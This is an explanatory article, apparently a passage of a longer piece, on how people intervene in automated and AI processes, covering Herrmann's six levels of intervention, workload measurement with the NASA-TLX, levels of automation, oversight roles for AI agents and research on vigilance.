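# Levels of human intervention in AI processes and the mental effort they require

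## What does it mean to intervene in an AI process, and how is mental effort measured?

A person intervenes in an AI process by temporarily changing something a machine would otherwise do alone. For example, a driver might halt an automatic parking manoeuvre while children walk past, or a purchasing clerk might hold back an order that warehouse software has generated. Employers and lawmakers often count on such interventions as a safeguard against bad AI outputs, but each one takes effort, because the person has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to change, and check whether the change had the intended result. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Thomas Herrmann (2026) ranked interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require. The ranking is based on a theory of how people plan their actions, not on measurements,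 so any test of it has to draw on research into attention and workload, much of which began with aircraft pilots.

### What counts as an intervention

The definition goes back to the human-computer interaction paper *Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017), which describes an intervention as a user action that "initiates a diversion from the predefined behavior" of a running automated system. Their argument starts with airline pilots. People find it hard to watch an automatic system for hours and then react in a crisis, and watching is of little use while the system does what the user wants. Schmidt and Herrmann therefore propose that people leave the routine to the machine and step in only for exceptions. Interventions in this sense are unplanned, rare, quick to start, and immediate in effect.

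Schmidt and Herrmann use the term granularity of control for the number of actions a person needs to get the result she wants. They illustrated it with three cars. In an ordinary car, the driver parks by hand, assessing the situation and correcting the steering, speed or brakes every 100 to 500 milliseconds. A 30-second manoeuvre would take 60 to 300 of these small assessments. In a car with parking assistance, she takes two steps, choosing a space and starting the procedure. In a driverless car, she gets out and the car finds a space itself. When she intervenes in an automated process, she typically has to return to finer-grained control for a while. The further the automation has removed her from the controls, the more she has to catch up on before she can use them.

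Herrmann continues the example in a later chapter, where the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take the wheel and park by hand, stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, or instruct the car to change direction at a greater distance from the obstacle, just this once. All three protect the tree, but they require quite different kinds of thinking.

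The chapter also tightens the definition by treating limited duration, which in 2017 was a recommendation to designers, as the property that all interventions share. The automation resumes after a set time or a certain event, and the user can see that it has. Herrmann uses the term "intervenability" for an interface's support of the whole range of useful interventions, including ending and undoing them. According to Herrmann, no system yet offers the full range, but single instances are common. Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling describe one in *Intervention and EUD*, the "party button" on many central heating systems, which keeps the house warm for one night before the normal schedule returns the next day.

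### Stopping, working around and reconfiguring

The most drastic alternative to intervening in an automated process is the emergency stop, which ends the process altogether. Restarting can be slow and expensive, so Herrmann expects people to avoid the button and let a flawed process run on. During an intervention, by contrast, the system stays active in the background, ready to take over again.

A workaround gets past a system without changing it. *From Interaction to Intervention*, by Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, borrows a definition from information systems theory, in which a workaround means deliberately doing something that the instructions, regulations or software imply one should not do. For example, a clerk might phone a supplier because the ordering software will not accept an urgent request. The designers of an intervention interface, by contrast, allow for exceptions, even though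 they cannot know in advance what the exceptions will be.

Reconfiguration is a lasting change to the system. Herrmann explains how it differs from intervention with the example of an office coffee machine that has a knob for more water or more powder. Turning the knob is an intervention if the setting applies to one cup, and a reconfiguration if the setting stays for the next person. When nearly everyone turns the knob the same way, it is time to change the default.

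The remaining option is to let the process run. This takes no effort at the moment of choosing, and with a decent system it is usually the right choice. Herrmann warns against making users permanently suspicious of AI, since needless checking adds to their workload and lowers the combined performance of person and machine.

Emergency braking assistants in trucks illustrate the risk of a system that drivers can only switch on or off. The assistant warns the driver of an imminent collision and then brakes by itself. Sometimes it brakes when the driver does not want it to, for instance when a car joining the motorway slips in close ahead, and some drivers switch it off. Schmidt and Herrmann write that drivers who then forget to switch it on again regularly cause accidents.

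There is little crash data to support that claim. Seiniger, Heinl and colleagues (2020) reviewed the rules then in force in *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Drivers could switch the assistant off without restriction, but it had to come back on at the next engine start. In Germany's in-depth accident database, the researchers found very few trucks with such an assistant, and none among the relevant rear-end crashes. They cited an earlier study that included at least one crash in which the assistant had reportedly been off. Later German investigations did find new lorries that had crashed with the assistant off, but according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2022), drivers apparently switch it off by choice, to follow the vehicle in front more closely, and not through a lapse of memory. In a German survey of more than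 500 truck drivers, summarised in ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026), 5% turned off emergency braking and 56% turned off lane keeping, while 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and system interventions distracting or annoying.

If a system switches itself back on, drivers don't have to remember to do it, whatever their reason for switching it off. Under UN rules agreed in 2022, drivers can switch the assistant off for only 15 minutes before it re-engages. The rules apply to new vehicle types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028, according to the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *emergency braking systems*. In Herrmann's terms, the time limit turns a shutdown into an intervention. A driver could presumably switch the assistant off again every 15 minutes, and Herrmann and colleagues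 had suggested in 2018 that designers should make frequent repetition difficult.

### Continuous control and case-by-case decisions

Parking and emergency braking are examples of continuous control, in which the automation steers a process that never stops for a decision. Schmidt and Herrmann mainly had such processes in mind. Herrmann's chapter adds case-by-case decisions, in which an AI system produces an output about a single item, such as an insurance claim, a suspected fraud or an order of goods. Intervening in these decisions often means overriding the output, that is, rejecting or altering it for that item. An override may affect a claimant for years, but it doesn't change how the system handles the next claim.

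In continuous control, the process usually sets the pace. The older UN rules for trucks required a 1.4-second warning phase before emergency braking, so a driver had roughly that long to keep a false alarm from triggering the brakes. An order in a warehouse system can wait in a queue until somebody looks at it, and Herrmann gives the example of a clerk who delays an order until a storm has passed. Unlike a collision, an order can also be undone, because a clerk can cancel it before the goods leave.

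The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Heating is controlled continuously, yet an hour of overheating does little harm and a resident can correct it without hurry. Some systems for detecting benefit fraud act on their own outputs before any official has seen the case, so the person concerned may already have suffered the consequences by the time a reviewer steps in. Schmidt and Herrmann distinguish reversing an action, which may be impossible, from reversing its impact, which may still be feasible. Some processes are mixed. In predictive maintenance, sensors monitor a pump continuously, but the plant operator judges each warning that the pump may fail as a separate case.

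For the person intervening, the practical difference is when they have to make the effort. A driver taking over a car has to make it within a few seconds, at a moment they did not choose. A reviewer checking claims makes many small efforts over a shift, and the strain comes from how many there are.

### Effort, workload and attention

Mental effort is the mental work a person actually puts into a task. Someone splitting a restaurant bill puts in more effort by carefully calculating each share than by dividing the total by four. Mental workload is the demands of a task relative to the mental capacity a person has available. A busy roundabout is a lighter load for a commuter who crosses it daily than for a learner.

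Attention is the limited capacity that people direct at some things at the expense of others, as when a driver turns down the radio to look for a house number. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes two models of attention. Daniel Kahneman treated attention as a single pool that people divide among tasks, and mental effort as the attention they allocate. Christopher Wickens argued for several pools, so that tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. For example, drivers can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and watching the road both require vision.

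Situation awareness means knowing what a process is doing, what that means and what it will do next. A cook with three pans on the stove has situation awareness if she knows which one will boil over first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

These terms are all less settled than one-line definitions suggest. Babaei and colleagues cite a count of 68 definitions of mental workload in the literature. The difference between effort and workload matters especially for Herrmann's ranking, which concerns effort, because most instruments measure workload. Pausing a machine takes little effort in itself, but an operator who has to do it while already handling two other alarms still has a high workload.

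### How researchers measure workload

The usual instrument is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s at NASA's Ames Research Center for studies of pilots. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, 522 papers used it between 2006 and 2024, according to a count that Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, cite. After a task, people rate it on six scales from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Here are the invented ratings of a clerk who has spent an hour checking AI decisions on insurance claims:

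| Scale | What the clerk rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How well she met her goals, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to perform at that level | 60 | 3 |
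| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 40 | 2 |

The simplest score, known as Raw TLX, is the plain average of the ratings, which here is 270/6, or 45. The original procedure adds weights. The clerk goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives 880/15, or about 59. Because the same hour of work gets a different score under each procedure, comparing studies that used different ones is of little use. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 comparisons of the two versions and found the raw version sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. Babaei and colleagues describe the raw average as the recommended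 method today.

A score of 45 is ordinary. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers with an average of 42, and two groups of people who scored 12.0 and 14.8 while only waiting. Nobody has established a "redline" above which workload is too high, and Hart doubted that one could hold across different tasks. The scale is also not linear, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60. Work with automation is harder still to measure because a single rating covers the whole period. A quiet shift with two frantic minutes may well get the same score as a shift of steady moderate work.

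Researchers can also measure performance on a secondary task. For example, a person presses a button whenever a tone sounds while they are driving. A slower response suggests that driving leaves less spare mental capacity. The method can detect strain that doesn't show in the person's driving, because people often keep driving well by trying harder. Its drawback, as Kuo and colleagues note, is that the extra task adds to the workload.

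Researchers also measure mental effort through bodily signals. Under mental load, pupils widen, heart rate tends to rise, and the heartbeat often becomes more regular. Researchers can track these signals from moment to moment without interrupting the work, but they need eye-trackers, electrodes or similar equipment, and they do not agree on which signal is most reliable.

### Why the measures disagree

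The results of these methods often do not rise and fall together, as they should if all the methods captured one underlying quantity. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, report work in which questionnaire scores and the readings of five kinds of physiological sensor were largely independent of one another. Low variability in heart rate is a standard sign of high workload, yet harder tasks raised the variability in some of the simulations they reviewed. They also tabulated ten comparisons between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, and people who reported a higher workload clearly performed worse in only four. In a simulated drive with 173 people under tiring conditions, the correlation between NASA-TLX scores and steady lane-keeping was 0.00.

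The measures disagree partly because people adjust how hard they try. A driver who tries harder in heavy traffic may keep her lane perfectly and report a high workload, while one who lowers her standards may drift but report a moderate workload. On very easy or very hard tasks, performance hardly changes with effort. Performance can also influence the ratings, since people who notice that they are doing badly tend to rate the task as more demanding. Questionnaires also depend on what people are aware of and remember, which may not match their heart or pupil responses. Matthews and colleagues conclude that measurement error alone cannot account for the disagreement and that "workload" probably covers several different things. The measures agree somewhat better when researchers follow the same person through easier and harder conditions than when they compare different people. This favours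 judging interventions with studies in which each participant tries several kinds.

Workload can be too low as well as too high. Early research dealt with overload, where demands exceed capacity and errors follow. Later work found that performance also suffers when a task demands too little, and many researchers now assume an inverted U, with the best performance at a moderate workload. Babaei and colleagues caution that this curve is too simple, since people can hold performance steady at either end by adjusting their effort or their goals. Still, underload is an obvious hazard for anyone who supervises automation that rarely fails, and it is one proposed reason for the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. Hart points out that people can report extremely high workload even for a watching task that seems undemanding, because boredom is itself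 a strain.

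## What are the six levels of intervention, and why are they ranked this way?

In Herrmann's ranking, the effort of an intervention comes mainly from planning. Pausing a machine takes almost no planning, so it comes first. Changing several automated processes that affect one another takes a lot, so it comes last. Each of the six levels has one version for continuous control and one for case-by-case decisions. The examples are Herrmann's, slightly filled out:

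| Level | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause or reject | Interrupt the process for a set time or until the situation changes. Example: a resident briefly suspends a burglar alarm. | Reject the output and let the system decide again after a deadline or when new information arrives. Example: a clerk delays an order until a storm has passed. |
| 2. Take detailed control or alter the outcome | Steer by hand for a while. Example: a driver takes the wheel until the car has passed a construction site. | Reject or alter the output for this one case. Example: a clerk enters the special requirements of an emergency. |
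| 3. Change data, thresholds or rules for now | Change something the automation uses to run the process. Example: a driver has the car go more slowly through beautiful scenery. | Change something the automation uses to decide the current case. Example: a clerk enters a rule that certain goods no longer get priority delivery. |
| 4. Change them to explore | Try out a change to see its effect on the process. Example: a resident raises the alarm threshold for the water level in a heating system to see whether the alarm was needed. | Try out a change to see its effect on the current case. Example: a dispatcher makes the route planner avoid one road to see whether rush-hour deliveries get faster. |
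| 5. Change them for the future | Change the settings for a coming period. Example: a gardener reduces automatic watering for several days. | Change the settings for certain types of future case. Example: a clerk delays some kinds of order until a supplier has updated its warranties. |
| 6. Influence several interdependent processes | Change one or more processes while allowing for side effects on others. Example: a resident delays several power-hungry appliances until the sun is back. | Change several connected decisions while allowing for side effects. Example: a manager holds an order until a court has ruled, although other deliveries depend on it. |

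Takeovers are at level 2, and overrides are at level 1 or 2. From level 3 upwards, people mostly change something the automation relies on rather than acting on the process directly. The change is temporary at every level, since a lasting one would be a reconfiguration.

### Why planning determines the order

Herrmann derived the order from action regulation theory, which comes from German work psychology and treats work as goal-directed behaviour. Windlinger, in *Action Regulation Theory*, traces its core to a feedback loop that three psychologists described in 1960. A person compares the situation with what she wants, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the two match. Someone straightening a picture goes through the loop several times in a few seconds. Larger tasks consist of loops inside loops, so straightening the picture may be part of decorating a room, which is part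 of moving house. People plan the large loops only roughly and fill in details as they go, so they don't have to replan the move when a nail bends.

Some loops take far more thought than others. A driver makes practised movements, such as changing gear, without conscious attention as long as nothing disturbs them. Overtaking a cyclist follows a learned pattern that the driver adapts to familiar signals. Finding a new route when a bridge is closed requires conscious analysis and planning, which Windlinger describes as laborious, limited by mental resources, and possible only one step at a time.

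Herrmann distinguishes five parts of an action: setting a goal, orientation (finding out what is going on and what it means for the goal), planning, monitoring, and processing feedback. The first two lead to the decision to intervene, so Herrmann places them before the intervention and does not count them towards its level. The ranking compares only how much planning the intervention takes and how much the person has to adjust the plan after seeing the results.

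On this basis, a pause is easy because the person only has to watch the situation and decide when the automation should resume. Taking detailed control is slightly harder, but people can fall back on existing plans and unconscious routines. To change a threshold, the person has to anticipate what the automation will do differently. Exploration is harder because she can't be sure that the change will work, so she also has to watch the results and revise her plan. A change for next week is harder again because the feedback comes late, so she has to think more through beforehand. When several processes are connected, she also has to consider how a change to one affects the others.

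*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) applies the same kind of loop to people and machines working together. In its example, a technician and an automatic controller can each read an industrial oven's temperature, compare it with a target and adjust the heat. If they share the task, they can interfere with each other by using incomplete information or aiming at conflicting targets. This suggests a source of effort that Herrmann's levels leave out, since even a simple correction can become tiring if the automation keeps working towards a different goal. Schrills and Franke offer their model as a framework for designers and leave open whether it predicts how users behave.

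### One pump warning, six responses

Herrmann's example of predictive maintenance shows how the levels build on one another. An AI system warns a plant operator that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. New systems of this kind often give false alarms. Herrmann describes responses at levels 1, 3 and 4. The responses at the other levels extend the example, and all the figures are invented.

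At level 1, the operator ignores the warning and lets the old pump run, with a spare ready. Her only planning decision is how long to wait.

At level 2, she alters the outcome for this case. The system has drafted a work order for a replacement, and she changes it to an inspection during Thursday's planned stop. She has written hundreds of work orders, so she can do this largely by routine.

She moves to level 3 by raising the warning threshold for this pump from 0.5 to 0.8 bar until Thursday. Now she has to anticipate how the system will behave. A worn bearing, the fault she most needs to know about, might cause fluctuations of 0.7 bar, which would no longer trigger a warning.

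If she isn't sure that 0.8 bar is right, she can explore, which is level 4. Herrmann's operator looks up old cases in which the system correctly predicted a failure and checks whether the warning would still have appeared with the higher threshold. She also needs to know how many false alarms the change would remove. Suppose the records contain 8 correct warnings and 12 false ones. A threshold of 0.8 bar would have removed 10 of the false warnings, but also 2 of the correct ones. If a needless replacement costs €4,000 and an unexpected breakdown costs €30,000 more than a planned replacement, the higher threshold would have saved €40,000 and cost €60,000. She would have to try a lower value and recalculate.

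A level 5 response concerns a period that hasn't started yet. Next month the plant will pump a thicker liquid for two weeks, which will make the pressure fluctuate even in healthy pumps, so the operator sets a higher threshold for those two weeks in advance. She has to estimate how large the harmless fluctuations will be and consider what happens if production starts late. She won't find out whether she was right until pumping starts.

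At level 6, she also considers a second pump, which shares the load with the first. The plant has one spare for both. If she runs the first pump more gently to make it last, the second works harder and its pressure may start to fluctuate too. Her own intervention might then cause a new warning, or she might use up the spare on the wrong pump.

In this example the order seems right, because each response gives the operator more to keep in mind. But it is odd that Herrmann puts ignoring the warning at level 1, because the operator in the chapter ignores it to see whether the prediction comes true, which is an experiment. The chapter adds that a rejection becomes more demanding when someone has to observe its effects. The same response could therefore belong at level 1 or level 4, depending on why she chooses it.

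### Weak points of the ranking

Herrmann did not test the levels in experiments, which would be difficult because the problems that call for intervention are exceptional and hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Readers can still compare the ranking with the theory behind it and with the chapter's examples.

The most serious gap in the ranking is that it leaves out the work that comes before the intervention. To reject the pump warning sensibly, the operator has to judge whether the pump might really fail and whether replacing it is worth the money. This could take an hour with the pressure records, but the level depends only on the click that rejects the warning and what follows it. An insurance reviewer who reads a 40-page file before rejecting the AI's decision is therefore at level 1, along with a driver who stops the car from parking itself because she sees children behind it.

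Leaving out this earlier work makes sense when comparing responses to the same problem, because the operator has to understand what is wrong with the pump whichever response she chooses. It makes much less sense when comparing jobs, because a job that consists entirely of level 1 rejections may be exhausting if each one needs careful reading. Even with the same pump, the omission makes the higher levels look slightly easier than they are, since choosing a new threshold takes more knowledge than ignoring one warning.

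Time pressure can also change the ranking. A driver who takes the wheel a kilometre before a construction site can probably rely on routine. If she has only a few seconds, she has to work out where the other cars are while steering. Windlinger lists time pressure and interruptions among the conditions that make it harder to regulate an action. By the standards of action regulation theory, an urgent takeover at level 2 may well take more effort than an unhurried change to a rule at level 3.

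Experience matters for a similar reason. In the theory, a task's complexity depends on how the person's skills compare with what the situation requires. An engineer who adjusts thresholds every week may do it by routine, while a new clerk has to think hard about altering a single order, so each type of intervention can have a fixed level only for people with roughly the same experience.

Several of Herrmann's examples don't fit neatly into the levels. The chapter gives the short command "slow down" as an example of level 2, but puts reducing a car's speed in a scenic landscape at level 3. Entering data about an emergency is at level 2 in the list of examples, although the definitions put changes to data at level 3. Delaying an order because of a storm is at level 1, while adjusting the timing of an order is at level 2 elsewhere. One could argue that "slow down" belongs at level 2 because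 the driver feels the effect at once and can correct it, whereas setting a lower speed for the next 20 kilometres takes some foresight. But then the level depends on how much foresight a person needs on a given occasion, and the type of intervention is only a rough guide to that. Assigning a level is even harder when people control a system by typing or speaking, because a few extra words, such as "whenever it rains" after "slow down", can turn a command into a rule.

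The list ranks the levels on a single scale, but they differ in several ways. The first three differ in what the person changes, while exploration differs in purpose, changes for the future in timing, and changes to connected processes in scope. One intervention can fit several levels. For example, an operator who tries out a threshold for next month on two connected pumps is exploring, making a future change and changing interdependent processes. Higher levels also don't always take more effort. Cutting back the watering for a few days is at level 5, yet most gardeners would find it easier than checking 20 old pump warnings at level 4. Delaying several appliances until the sun is back takes only a few pauses, and it becomes hard only if the appliances depend on one another in ways the resident has to work out.

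The ranking is therefore most convincing when one person compares responses to a single problem and has enough time. An experimenter could test this by giving plant operators similar pump warnings, asking each operator to respond in several ways, and measuring the effort each response takes. Timing their diagnosis separately would show whether the intervention is the hard part.

### Scales that rank the machine

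Most other scales in this field rank how much the machine does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents within companies, recounts the best known one, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the version that later researchers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 it acts by itself, and it always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

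People make fewer decisions as the level of automation rises, but they may have to watch more closely. If a purchasing system waits for approval, a clerk can go to lunch and find the orders still there when she comes back. If the system sends each order after ten minutes unless she objects, she doesn't have to approve anything, but she has to keep looking at the screen, even on a day when she changes nothing.

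A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A pump system might collect and analyse pressure data automatically but leave the choice of repair to the operator. Parasuraman and his co-authors also stressed that automation changes what people do and can give them the new task of coordinating with the machine.

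The four functions add to Herrmann's levels by showing where in the process a person can intervene. Herrmann makes a similar distinction between sensing, deciding and acting. In the example of the car and the tree, standing in the way affects sensing, increasing the turning distance affects deciding, and pressing a button each time the car should change direction affects acting. To choose well, the driver needs to know where the problem is. If the camera under the car is dirty, changing the turning distance won't help much, and she may change it several times before she thinks of cleaning the lens. Finding the problem is part of orientation, so it doesn't raise the level of the intervention, however long it takes.

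### Gates and switches

People often describe human involvement as "in the loop" or "on the loop" without agreeing on what the phrases mean. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it produces decisions by itself but she can prevent or change them. The division falls between level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the system waits for approval, and level 6, where it allows time for a veto. Baum and Laux point out that this is only one step on the scale, although it changes the kind of role the person has.

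Interventions in Herrmann's sense are mostly actions at a switch, since they change what an automated process would otherwise do. Compulsory approval is part of the normal process, so a clerk intervenes if she changes an order's quantity before signing it off, but not if she approves it as proposed. At a gate, she has to attend to every order, so her work depends on how many there are, whereas at a switch she may do nothing for hours but still has to notice the one order that is wrong. Baum and Laux argue that moving people from in the loop to on the loop changes the mental demands without reducing them, and may make effective oversight harder, because people have to stay vigilant over a process they aren't actively shaping. Their argument is theoretical and based on earlier work on the "ironies of automation", and they report no measurements of their own.

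They also distinguish interventions on the loop by timing. A person can watch a system and intervene immediately, review its records later and adjust it for the future, or set limits before it acts. Automatic emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Herrmann ranks adjusting a system for future situations at level 5, so it takes more effort than braking herself, but she can do it while parked and consult the manual. When an automated process is very fast, a person may be able to carry out only the interventions that take more planning.

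One person can have both roles at the same time. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless she objects. She is a gate for lane changes, which puts her in the loop, and a switch for the route, which puts her on the loop. Using either phrase for the whole job is therefore a poor guide to how demanding it is.

### Users of AI agents

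AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching the web, running code and writing a document. For these, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels named after the role of the user. They illustrated all five with the same agent and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The last column matches the roles to Herrmann's interventions, which Feng and colleagues did not do:

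| User's role | What the user can do | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as search terms or summaries | Few, since the user is already in charge and little runs automatically |
| Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares out the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time | Pausing, taking detailed control, changing the plan |
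| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, pauses the agent and requests changes by message, but may have no way to take over | Pausing and changing instructions, but often no detailed control |
| Approver | Specifies which actions need approval, supplies passwords, and confirms or rejects important steps | Rejecting a step, setting rules before the work begins |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch | None, because the off-switch ends the process |

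As the agent becomes more autonomous, the user has fewer ways to intervene. Users lose detailed control first, although it is near the bottom of Herrmann's ranking. A consultant who dislikes one paragraph of the report can't rewrite it herself. She has to describe the problem in a message, predict how the agent will interpret it, and check the new version. By Herrmann's reasoning about planning and feedback, this may well take more effort than fixing the paragraph by hand.

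Feng and colleagues expect the role of approver to suit tasks with many minor decisions, because the agent relieves the user of excessive mental load. They also warn that users may lose interest and approve things without thinking. The collaborator communicates with the agent most often and probably has the most to do. However, Feng and colleagues haven't measured the effort any role requires. They propose a test of how much help an agent needs to complete a task. It would start with no user involvement and add more in each round until the agent succeeds. The kind of user involvement in the successful round would determine the agent's level of autonomy, but that level would not measure how hard the user worked.

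They argue that the designer chooses how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a simple calculator program can run all day unsupervised. A more capable agent therefore doesn't automatically make the user's work easier or harder, because that depends on what the designer requires the user to do.

Companies can also use these five roles to assess risk, as in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which calls for stricter controls as autonomy increases. Anyone comparing such scales has to check whether a label describes the AI or the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of definitions and benchmarks, presents the roles alongside an older scale on which the "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user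 and the agent leads the work.

### Do levels predict effort?

The main criticism of such scales is that they predict little about real, complex work. Researchers have mostly debated this for levels of automation, which many experiments have studied. The evidence in favour of the scales comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013), which analysed 18 experiments together. As automation increased, people generally performed better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed.

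Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, found that only four of those 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and that most used laboratory tasks. In an experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no clear relationship with any of six measures, including workload. Jamieson and Skraaning also studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. More automation made no clear difference to the operators' routine performance or workload, and their situation awareness improved, contrary to the usual prediction.

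These results are a reason for caution, but a few studies can't settle the matter. The method of comparison ranks two conditions differently only if the difference between them is statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily miss a modest relationship. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the method, and they accept that levels may give useful predictions for simple work.

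Their second argument is that several airlines built their policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them. According to a report for the US aviation regulator, the airlines concluded that the policies had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations, and nobody can say which combination is "higher". At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop response is only an anecdote, but the airlines' decision followed experience with training and flying.

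Researchers who defend levels make fairly modest claims for them. The engineer David Kaber admitted that the predictions were unreliable but argued that levels are handy and that designers have nothing better. He wanted more detailed levels, but Jamieson and Skraaning replied that more detail won't help if the underlying concept is wrong. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the levels as a model of trade-offs, which researchers could simplify or extend to meet some of Kaber's concerns. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan, who introduced the levels, has written that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

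Driving research shows that mental workload can vary within a single level. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the studies of partly automated driving and found that their results were inconsistent. In some studies the automation led to an unfavourable workload, and in others the workload was about the same as in manual driving.

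Herrmann ranks what the person does, so evidence about levels of automation doesn't directly count against the six levels of intervention. But the airlines' objection still applies, because people can combine interventions just as pilots combine automatic functions, and a single ranking can't represent those combinations. The criticism weakens the order of the interventions more than the list itself. A designer could still use the table to check whether an operator can pause the process, alter one result, and try out a change safely, even if trying out a change turns out to be easier than taking control.

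*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) offers another way to classify human work with AI. It sorts 105 studies of AI-assisted decisions into seven patterns, according to who does what and when. For example, a person may see the AI's answer immediately, request it, or decide first and then compare. This captures part of the orientation that Herrmann's levels leave out, since someone who decides first has done most of the thinking before any override. The review found that simple patterns dominate, and that people in many of these studies do little more than choose from a menu or click a button. Such experiments can show how people accept, reject or alter a single result, but they offer little evidence about changing rules, planning for future cases or managing side effects.

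## Can a person watch an automated process and take over in time?

Herrmann puts pausing a continuous process at level 1 and taking detailed control of it at level 2, so both should take little effort. A driver can pause an automatic parking manoeuvre by stopping the car, but if she switches off the automation at 110 km/h, she has to steer and brake immediately, so pausing is hard to distinguish from taking control. The ranking also leaves out the hour she may have spent watching before either intervention. Whether she takes over in time depends largely on that hour and on how much road is left when she has to intervene.

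### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines, and in 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. For two hours, observers watched a hand move in regular steps round a plain white clock face and reported its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

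Later experiments confirmed the early drop, though not its exact timing. *Underload on the Road*, a study of drivers in partly automated cars, puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, an individual's performance rarely follows the smooth curve that describes groups, so an employer can't assume that everybody is fit to watch for 20 minutes and unfit after 30.

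A watcher's detection rate can fall because he gets worse at telling signals from the background or because he becomes more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity, d′, which is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a watcher at first reports 80% of the double jumps and wrongly reports 10% of the ordinary ones. His d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. An hour later he reports only 62% of the double jumps, but his false alarms have fallen to 3.5%. His d′ is now 0.31 + 1.81, which is still 2.12, so he can tell the jumps apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to report a double one.

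Hemmerich and colleagues report that lapses of attention and this kind of caution have predicted the decline more consistently than a loss of sensitivity has. This matters because a clearer display should help someone who can't make out the signal, but someone who has become reluctant to report it may need to hear that a few false alarms are acceptable.

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline is largely a product of the laboratory, where people watch because an experimenter makes them and nothing happens if they miss a signal. One study of mammogram reading, where a miss could be fatal, gives his argument some support, since sensitivity did not fall over time. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events even in realistic conditions, and that military and surveillance work shows similar declines. The laboratory result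 seems to hold at least for drivers.

### Exhausted or bored?

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that watching is demanding. They reviewed performance, workload ratings, brain measures and reports of stress, and concluded that watching reduces people's engagement and increases their distress, more so when the task is difficult. For decades, psychologists had regarded watching as easy work that people did badly because it failed to keep them alert, but Grier et al. (2003) attributed failures of vigilance to a decline in information-processing resources, not arousal.

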